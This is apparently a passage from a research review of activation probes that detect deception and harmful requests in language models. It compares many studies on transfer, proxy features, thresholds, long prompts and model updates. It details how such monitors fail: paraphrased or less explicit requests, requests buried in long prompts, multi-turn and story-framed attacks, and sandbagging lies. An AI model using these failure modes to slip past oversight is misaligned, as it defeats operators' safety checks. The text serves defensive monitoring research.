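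They then prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The probe trained on contrasting instructions reached only 0.68, so it seems to handle this kind of lie badly whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The follow-up probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

### The right information and the wrong direction

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used refitting to find out why a deception probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fails on new kinds of lie. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, then trained separate probes on each of those:

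| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the right-hand column did well on held-out examples, so the activations contained the information, but the probe trained on role-play had learned the wrong direction for reading it.

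However, a probe trained on the insider-trading reports could be using a cue that exists only in those reports. Yoo and Skapars' next experiment makes this less likely. They split the activations into *principal components*: the direction along which the role-play activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. They used labelled test data to search the top 100 components for a small set on which a probe would transfer well, but still learned the probe's weights from role-play. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance with about 14.

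The probe could therefore have learned a much better direction from the role-play data. But the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so training on role-play did not show which components to keep. An operator without labelled examples of the new lies couldn't repeat the search. Yoo and Skapars tried to replace the search by having a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast was general. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the reports but only to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. These results all come from one small model and one training dataset.

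### When the lie is "I don't know"

Probes do much worse than chance on one kind of lie. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four open models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on other lies and tested them on these denials in a Mistral model. Most had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.16. A probe that was trained on part of the same data and read the activations after a follow-up question reached about 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents false denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications.

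A simpler possible explanation is that the probe treats "I don't know" as something honest speakers say, with no reversal in how the model represents lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of the 139 lies in the Llama-3.3-70B version of this dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Suppose a probe gives every denial the same low deception score and every other reply the same high score. A random lie then scores above a random honest reply in 0.7% of pairs and ties in 15.5%, so the AUROC is 0.007 + 0.155/2 = 0.08, close to the 0.12 that the benchmark's own probe scored on this dataset.

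The probe's performance also depends on the layer. A probe trained on contrasting instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of the Llama model and 0.936 at layer 40. But the higher score also depends on the wording of the replies. The layer-40 probe's AUROC was 0.593 among replies that deny knowledge, and 0.779 among replies consisting of exactly "I do not know the answer." The honest and dishonest denials answer different questions, and even a random direction can pick up that difference. About one random direction in 40 scored above 0.733 on the same replies.

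Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction for whether the model has the knowledge to answer a question. They gave it questions it could answer and questions nobody could, placed the same denial after each, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. On identically worded denials, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above nearly all random directions. It passed that test only narrowly in Qwen and failed it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test on. The direction seems closer to detecting that the model represents its reply as false. But questions nobody can answer may differ from questions that only the model can't answer, so the direction may not measure knowledge alone.

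### Transfer across languages and model families

If deception had a similar geometry in many models, researchers could build a probe on one and use it on another. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this with small models from three families: Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Their activation vectors have different lengths and meanings, so Nyoma recorded the cosine similarity between each activation and those for 48 fixed prompts. Each activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, and each position in the list refers to the same prompt in every model.

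Probes trained on one family of lies had a mean AUROC of 0.933 on the others. When the lies also came from a different setting, such as a bluffing game instead of a fictional story, the mean was 0.821. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so a probe could succeed by detecting length. Nyoma therefore added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The scores across languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained between 0.87 and 0.90. Transfer collapsed or inverted in the pairings with Phi-3, and from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to almost zero. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so the original result may have depended on length, or the filler may have disrupted the test.

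Even when the prompts are matched for length, only the deceptive ones contain an instruction to lie, so a probe that recognised a request for falsehood in any language would also score 1.000. The bluffing game makes it unlikely that the probe relied on a particular phrase, but its instructions also require the model to make the user believe something false. The results therefore support a shared representation of being asked to deceive, at least across languages and two of the three families, but they provide little evidence about spontaneous lies.

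### One general probe or several targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues argue for matching probes to types of deception. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets in Gemma 2 9B. The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected on separate validation examples, reached 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797. On a test about facts the model knew but had a reason to misstate, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

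The 0.797 is biased upward because they chose each probe after seeing its score on the test data. Two checks suggest the benefit is partly real. The best probe on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type, the matched probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, although it was among the top three in only eight.

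They also found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%, and they conclude that the probes detect intent. But the instruction is the training label, so performance would depend on the wording in the same way if a probe detected only which role the prompt had assigned.

More varied training data doesn't reliably help either. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and tested them on lies with many different motives. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest replies correctly classified, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original method. Moustafa and colleagues trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture, and the mixture was never the best choice. Broader training did help Al Zami and colleagues, whose probes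 had a mean AUROC on new datasets of 0.732 after training on one dataset and 0.850 after training on five.

Another way to build a general detector is to find directions that separate the honest characters a model plays from the deceptive ones. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that training probes on three such directions improved transfer for most pairs of datasets. When Al Zami and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered the mean to 0.639. A single direction from a larger set of characters reached 0.916 without any labelled lies, but the same approach reached only 0.453 in Qwen2.5-72B, where ordinary probes reached 0.559.

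Running several targeted probes together also increases false positives. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of honest replies, then 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of honest replies are flagged by at least one probe. The true figure would be lower because many of these probes respond to the same replies, but that overlap also means they cover fewer distinct kinds of lie than their names suggest.

The choice depends on what the operator knows about the lies. If the operator has labelled examples of a particular kind, training on them directly works best. Natarajan and colleagues' probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets this way, though such probes may learn cues specific to those examples. If the operator can describe the lie but has no examples of it, a matched instruction is more useful. If nobody has anticipated the lie, an instruction can't be matched to it, so a probe trained on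 many kinds of lies is more sensible. Its training data should include sycophantic lies, which truth probes often miss in chat models.

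## Harmfulness directions and what they track instead

Deception probes look for a property of the model's reply. Harmfulness probes usually read the user's request before the model replies, so that an operator can block the request or send it to a slower check. Besides harmfulness itself, such a probe might track alarming words, the phrasing typical of harmful requests, or the model's own plan to refuse. Each candidate would score these five requests differently:

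| Request | Harmfulness | Trigger words | Phrasing | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb", which the model refuses | High | High | High | High |
| "How to make bread", which the model answers | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A request for synonyms to "murder" in an essay, which the model answers | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A harmful request in bland wording, which the model answers | High | Low | Low | Low |
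| A plain history question, which an overcautious model refuses | Low | Low | Low | High |

All four candidates agree on the first row and on most everyday harmless requests, and the usual training data contain little else. Their labels are therefore nearly identical on these data, and we can find out which candidate a probe tracks only by testing it on requests like those in the other rows.

### Detection on new collections of requests

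Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in seven chat models from three families. The harmful examples came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. On held-out requests from the same collections, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests, the probes flagged between 0% and 43.4%. Even on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one probe flagged only 0.5% of HarmBench.

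The models themselves could recognise these requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a request was harmful, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time on every collection. This suggests a proxy failure, since the probes missed something the models could work out.

A simple text classifier with no access to the language model did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. It used *naive Bayes*, which adds up the evidence from individual words and short phrases. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A probe's 99% accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording.

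HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is just its detection rate at the threshold set in training. The collapse in accuracy could mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, or only that the threshold is misplaced, as it was when Shire and Kim updated a model but kept the same probe.

Wang and colleagues tested a Gemma-3-27B probe on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions, and it flagged 20.8% of them but only 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Whenever a flagged Dolly instruction is paired with a missed HarmBench request, the harmless instruction has the higher score. Such pairs make up 0.208 × 0.835 = 17% of all pairs, so the probe's AUROC for separating the two collections was at most 0.83. It may have been much lower, but accuracy at one threshold isn't enough to tell.

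Studies that report AUROC also find a loss, but a smaller one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 collections of prompts. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher under ordinary cross-validation, where every collection appears in training, than when whole collections were left out. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a probe can easily learn differences between collections. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) left out one of seven benchmarks at a time, across nine models. The overall AUROC on the missing benchmark was 0.842 for the best single layer and 0.889 for two methods that combine layers. One of those two methods used differences of means, which separated the training benchmarks less sharply than optimised boundaries, but its performance dropped less on new benchmarks.

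The probes in both studies were trained on many collections, whereas each of Wang and colleagues' probes took its harmful requests from a single source. That probably explains part of why the probes in the two studies lost only 10 or 15 points, while Wang and colleagues' failed almost completely.

### Phrasing and trigger words

To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request about bombs became one about bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless versions. The table gives the results for HarmBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training data:

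| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless versions flagged | Paraphrased harmless versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0% |

The probes still flagged most of the requests after word substitutions made them harmless, but flagged very few of these harmless versions once they were paraphrased. This is strong evidence that phrasing matters, although two details weaken it. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions, so the test doesn't show whether a paraphrased harmful request would also go unflagged. Word-for-word substitution can also produce odd sentences, which the paraphrase would have smoothed out, so the probes may have reacted partly to the oddness.

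Trigger words also affected Wang and colleagues' probes. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that use alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each type of harm, using ten harmful prompts per type and harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes' mean accuracy was about 0.90 on held-out prompts and 0.60 to 0.65 on other collections. The researchers then listed the individual words that scored highest on some of the probes. The top-ten lists for "weapon" and "data theft" shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

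At nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of these probes' 55 weight vectors, although each probe was named for a different concept. This may be because all the probes had Alpaca as their harmless class, so each could learn what distinguishes Alpaca from other text.

Harm probes detect more than word frequencies. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations to recognise harmful requests, froze them, and tested them on labels from an outside source. The probes achieved an AUROC between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a frozen classifier based on word frequencies, although the two kinds of classifier can perform similarly on familiar data.

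### Harmfulness and the plan to refuse

The last candidate, the model's plan to refuse, depends on the model as well as the text, because two models may respond differently to the same request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that a model represents the two properties at different token positions. A chat model receives a request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its turn. They found that activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last of the fixed tokens cluster by whether the model will refuse.

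The post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also tests the harmfulness and refusal directions by steering. It adds a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.

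Zhao and colleagues used this to build a monitor called *Latent Guard*, which compares the activations at the end of a request with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. It could recognise a harmful request even when a misleading prompt has led the model to answer. They report that it performs about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, or better.

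What a probe tracks depends on its training labels as well as the position. Li and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations, taken at the end of the whole prompt. One predicted whether the request was harmful, and the other predicted whether the reply would be unsafe. For a violent request that the model then refused, the first probe gave 0.998 and the second 0.069. On Llama-3.1-8B, the second kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.973 among harmful requests only, so it could separate those that would get unsafe replies from those that would not. An operator who wants to predict the model's behaviour should train the probe on behaviour, but that probe will not independently measure whether the request is harmful.

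### Comparing models that disagree

To separate harmfulness from refusal, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses requests that some models refuse and others answer. It studies 15 models and 38 ways of reading harm from activations, at the same two token positions that Zhao and colleagues used.

Take two models, A and B, and keep only the requests on which they disagree. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's monitor for predicting A's own refusals on those requests, and let π_BA be the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

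Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Here is an example with four requests:

| Request | Model A | Model B | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Answers | Refuses | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If both monitors give the shared score, requests 1 and 2 outscore requests 3 and 4 in three of the four pairs, so π_AB = 0.75. Model B refuses the requests that A answers and answers the ones that A refuses, so π_BA = 0.25 and Π = 0. Any shared score would give Π = 0 on these requests for the same reason. If each monitor instead gives its own model's score, π_AB = 1, π_BA = 0.75 and Π = 0.75, because each monitor's scores mostly match its own model's decisions.

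For Latent Guard, the median Π over pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, Π was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply opens with a typical refusal word. These results support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different information. But a Π near zero shows only that a score doesn't follow the individual model. If every model had the same plan to refuse certain requests, or the same reaction to the word "murder", Π would still be zero.

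### Independence and detection

Mishra and colleagues then measured how many harmful requests the monitors catch, using 2,248 reworded requests that appear to belong to the wrong class. The harmful requests were disguised, and the harmless ones sounded alarming or resembled an attempt to mislead the model. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused.

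| Monitor | Reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard | End of request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe | End of request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard | Just before reply | 0.78 | 44% |

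The linear probe and the first two text classifiers learned from the same 4,000 labelled requests. A classifier using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning, did about as well as the linear probe. The probe therefore uses more information than word frequencies, but overall little that an outside model couldn't get from the text.

Moving Latent Guard to the position just before the reply raised its detection rate to 44%. The median gain over refusal within a model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than it appears in the table. Mishra and colleagues give three reasons to think this gain comes from reading the model's decision in finer detail.

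- Directions built purely to detect refusal caught 40% to 45% of the harmful requests, about the same as Latent Guard.
- The researchers had counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in other words.
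- Training a linear probe at this position on more harm labels made it worse. Its gain over refusal went from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, while its Π fell by about half.

The same pattern held across all 38 readers on the reworded requests. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the model's refusal by 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of at most 0.18 gained at most 3 points. An operator who wants a second opinion on the model needs a reader with a low Π, but the readers with the highest detection rates all had a high Π.

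This matters most when a misleading prompt succeeds, because a disguise that lowers the model's inclination to refuse also lowers a score that measures that inclination. The score can also be wrong when the model refuses a harmless request. When asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay, Gemma-3-12B refused, and the monitor just before its reply also flagged the request. Llama-3-8B answered the same request, and only the monitor at the end of the request flagged it.

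However, a monitor can be useful even if it catches no more harmful requests than the model refuses, since an operator can use both. If a monitor and the model each catch 32% of harmful requests, together they could catch between 32% and 64%, depending on the overlap. Whether the monitors or the models caught more varied by type of request. The models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests surrounded by a justification, and most activation monitors caught more. When the wording had changed only superficially, the models refused 65%, and most monitors reading activations at the end of the request caught fewer. In all 15 models, the linear probe also ranked requests with such justifications clearly better than the sentence-embedding classifier did, so activations add useful information for this type.

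Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much the harmful requests that monitors catch overlap with those that the model refuses, using more and less explicit wording. When the wording was less explicit, the model answered far more of the requests and its internal harm reading fell, even though the intent was the same. Two activation probes, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless traffic, caught about 70% of the requests that the model refused but just over 20% of those that it answered. Text classifiers showed the same tendency, so probes copying the model's decision can't be the only cause. Karne's explanation is that models and monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Fine-tuning one text classifier on several wordings of each request, both harmful and harmless, closed most of the gap.

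### Legitimate requests on dangerous topics

Harmless test prompts are often about cooking or grammar, but a security analyst's legitimate questions may be about malware. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests this case with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and a similar form, but one is harmful and the other is legitimate. For example, one asks for help deploying a malicious program, and the other asks for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one.

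Schwarz fitted difference-of-means probes in five models to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 instructions from Alpaca, then froze the directions and thresholds. The results on the main set of 70 pairs were:

| Measure | Range over five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary test data | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC on the matched requests | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs with the harmful request scored higher | 83%–93% |
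| Harmful requests flagged | 94%–100% |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 69%–99% |
| Average error after resetting the threshold | 23%–33% |

The last row is the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which would be 50% for guessing. Schwarz chose the new thresholds on some of the pairs and measured the error on the others, so a misplaced threshold explains only part of the failure.

The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair above the legitimate one but still made many errors, which can happen if topic affects the score more than intent does. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 0.9 and its legitimate partner 0.7, while a harmful request about locks scores 0.5 and its partner 0.3. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but any threshold low enough to flag both harmful requests also flags the legitimate malware request, and any threshold high enough to avoid that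 misses the harmful request about locks. The lowest average error any threshold can achieve is 25%, and the AUROC is 0.75.

Other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests made the opposite mistake. At their original thresholds, logistic regression and two nonlinear methods flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A new threshold helped logistic regression more than it helped the difference of means, but logistic regression's average error was still between 16% and 30%.

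The same probes almost never reacted to trigger words, flagging at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40% to 80% of them. So a good result on XSTest doesn't show that a probe will let legitimate work through. A word-frequency classifier trained on Schwarz's 200 requests had an AUROC of only 0.535 on the matched pairs, lower than the probes achieved, so the probes carried over something besides vocabulary.

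Probes trained on matched pairs did much better. In the three models Schwarz tried, their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contain the distinction, but probes trained on the original data didn't learn it. The matched pairs evidently still differ in wording, because a word-frequency classifier trained on them reached 0.955, so these results probably overstate how well the probes detect intent.

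Results also improved with better general data, even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted two other kinds of probe to about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, accounting for normal variation in the activations. With thresholds from the same source, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other sets of pairs, detection fell to between 56% and 91%. Several things changed at once, including the data and prompt format, so it isn't clear which mattered.

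Matched examples have also helped against *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested classifiers on clean twins, copies of an attacked conversation without the injected instruction. A standard probe flagged 80% of the twins. A better classifier flagged 59%, and adding clean twins to its training data reduced this to 17%. In applications absent from training, adding the twins reduced false alarms from 39% to 6%, but detection of plain injections also fell, from 89% to 58%.

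The choice of harmless examples affects which layer looks best. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), harm probes trained on English and tested on other languages worked best in early to middle layers when the harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from harmful ones. When the two kinds of prompts were similar, the best layers were much later. One would expect this if easy examples let a probe succeed with surface cues, which a model represents in earlier layers than the meaning of a request.

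### Why the high-stakes probes did better

McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations seem to contradict much of this. They learned from synthetic text, yet their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on six new collections, five of them written by people, which included medical notes and conversations about mental health. The study differs from the harm studies in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Schwarz | McKenzie and colleagues |
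|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Harmful request | Harmful request | Possible serious consequences |
| Training classes | From different collections | From different collections | From one generator |
| Tokens read | Last | Highest value over all tokens | Weighted average of all tokens |
| Test | Harmful or harmless collections | Pairs on the same topic | Both classes within each collection |
| Main measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC and error rates | AUROC |

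High stakes are easier to detect from topic than harmfulness is, because topic is a large part of what makes a conversation high-stakes but only a proxy for whether it is harmful. A request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it are both high-stakes, so a probe that recognises malware labels both correctly. If the label were "harmful", the same probe would be wrong about the request to analyse it.

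McKenzie and colleagues also took more care to remove shortcuts from the training data. GPT-4o wrote both classes, in varied tones, lengths and languages, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing which collection an example came from. Some low-stakes examples sound desperate, like a rant about where to have dinner. In the first version of the data, particular words revealed the class too often, so the researchers used a word-count classifier to find and remove those examples.

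The test was harder because each collection contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, so recognising the collection was no help. But it was also easier, because the researchers dropped texts whose stakes GPT-4o had rated 4 to 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and those where it was unsure. Probes are most likely to fail on borderline cases, like many of Schwarz's legitimate requests. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so the probes may have learned its particular idea of high stakes, although people who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels.

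Reading every token probably helped, since a probe that read only the last token performed consistently poorly, but it isn't enough by itself. A probe in Karne's study that used McKenzie and colleagues' preferred design also missed most of the harmful requests that the model answered.

On the less explicit requests, that probe had an AUROC of 0.92, about the same as the high-stakes probes on their new collections. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 22% of the requests that the model answered. The high-stakes probes also had a low detection rate, 43%, at the same false-alarm rate, so neither kind would be adequate as the only safeguard.

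Trigger words still affect the high-stakes probes despite the filtering. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. Training a harm probe with McKenzie and colleagues' method and testing it on Schwarz's pairs would show how much of their success came from the data and how much from the choice of concept.

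## Rankings that survive while thresholds fail

A harmfulness probe can rank requests as well as ever after a shift and still make many more wrong decisions, because each decision compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts, before the logistic function, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. If every score moves by the same amount, the results are:

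| Shift in all scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. But a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms to about 9,200. The downward shift is harder to notice because the operator sees fewer flags while the probe misses most harmful prompts.

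The probe still measures the same property after either shift, so moving the threshold by the same amount that the scores moved restores both original rates. No threshold could restore them for the style probe, or for the probes that scored Schwarz's matched requests partly by topic.

AUROC also hides problems because it averages over all thresholds, while an operator who allows 1% false alarms cares only about the highest-scoring harmless prompts. Alfano and colleagues tested their cyber-misuse probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe's AUROC was 0.962, slightly higher than that of three language models that read the text (0.948 to 0.957). When AUROC was limited to false-alarm rates up to 10% and rescaled so that chance was still 0.5, the probe scored 0.867, below the language models' 0.877 to 0.893.

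### Long inputs and many turns

The length of a prompt can change its probe score even if the request in it stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all the training prompts were short, as were the validation prompts they used to set the thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with requests buried in public code, and on conversations that turn malicious only after several messages.

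| Classifier | Long prompts: harmless flagged / attacks missed | Multi-turn: harmless flagged / attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% / 99.1% | 8.2% / 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0% / 87.9% | 3.3% / 35.9% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% / 1.7% | 75.4% / 5.4% |
| Attention probe, highest short window | 1.2% / 3.0% | 11.5% / 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% / 1.3% | 4.9% / 29.3% |
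| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% / 6.1% | 19.7% / 13.5% |

The first two probes missed only 14% and 10% of short attacks. They fail on long ones because they average over the whole prompt, though an attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all other tokens score −2. With 20 other tokens, the average is 3. With 900,000 other tokens, it is −1.9998, almost the same as the −2 for harmless code.

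Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues chose a probe design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a short request still stands out but a single odd token has less influence. This worked almost as well on long prompts as training on them directly, which cost 22 times as much. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found probes that also rely on maxima.

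The study reports error rates at only one threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the long-prompt failure a new threshold could have fixed. The averaging probe's error rates of 0.5% and 99.1% are compatible with an AUROC anywhere up to 0.995. In the example above, though, the request raises the average by only about 0.0002, which is probably much smaller than the ordinary variation between pieces of code.

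No design was best on every kind of shift, and the selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. The false-alarm figures for multi-turn conversations are also imprecise, because the test set seems to have had only 61 harmless conversations (every figure is a multiple of 1/61).

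### One threshold in several environments

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on long conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. In some, the tools ran in an isolated container, and in others a language model invented the tools' replies, which is cheaper. On conversations with real tools, a probe trained on invented replies had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.903 for one trained on real tools (both for false-alarm rates up to 10%, as above). A probe trained on real tools showed no loss on conversations with invented replies.

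Changing the source of the conversations mattered much more. Most of the simulated attacks came from the researchers' automated campaign. A probe trained only on that campaign scored 0.698 on data from deployment and outside vendors, while a probe trained on a similar amount of mixed data scored 0.836. Adding the other sources lowered the score on the campaign by only 0.007.

Even with mixed training data, one threshold gave very different error rates. Alfano and colleagues set it to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then kept it fixed:

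| Test source | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Users' coding sessions | 0.6% | – |
| Automated campaign | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake (vendor) | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 19.3% | 89.8% |

An upward shift in all scores would raise both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The Handshake data roughly fit that pattern when compared with the campaign, so a separate threshold might be enough there. On the Gray Swan data, the probe raised more false alarms but detected fewer attacks, which suggests that its ranking was worse. However, the 19.3% has a standard error of almost nine points. Alfano and colleagues leave transfer to other deployed systems as an open question.

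### Updates to the model under a frozen probe

A probe's scores can also change on the same prompts if a developer updates the model whose activations it reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of linear probe on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Some were *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights, or *QLoRA*, which does the same on a quantised model.

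After quantisation, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 combinations of model, probe, layer and training run, and it never fell below 0.70. It fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of combinations after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA, and ended below 0.70 in about 14% of the fine-tuned combinations. This is probably because quantisation is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

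The kind of probe also mattered. These figures cover all the updates together:

| What the probe detects | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Requests that call for refusal | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

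The high-stakes probe was fairly robust by AUROC, but it lost the most detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. That column is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so one or two of them determine the 1% threshold. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the first row.

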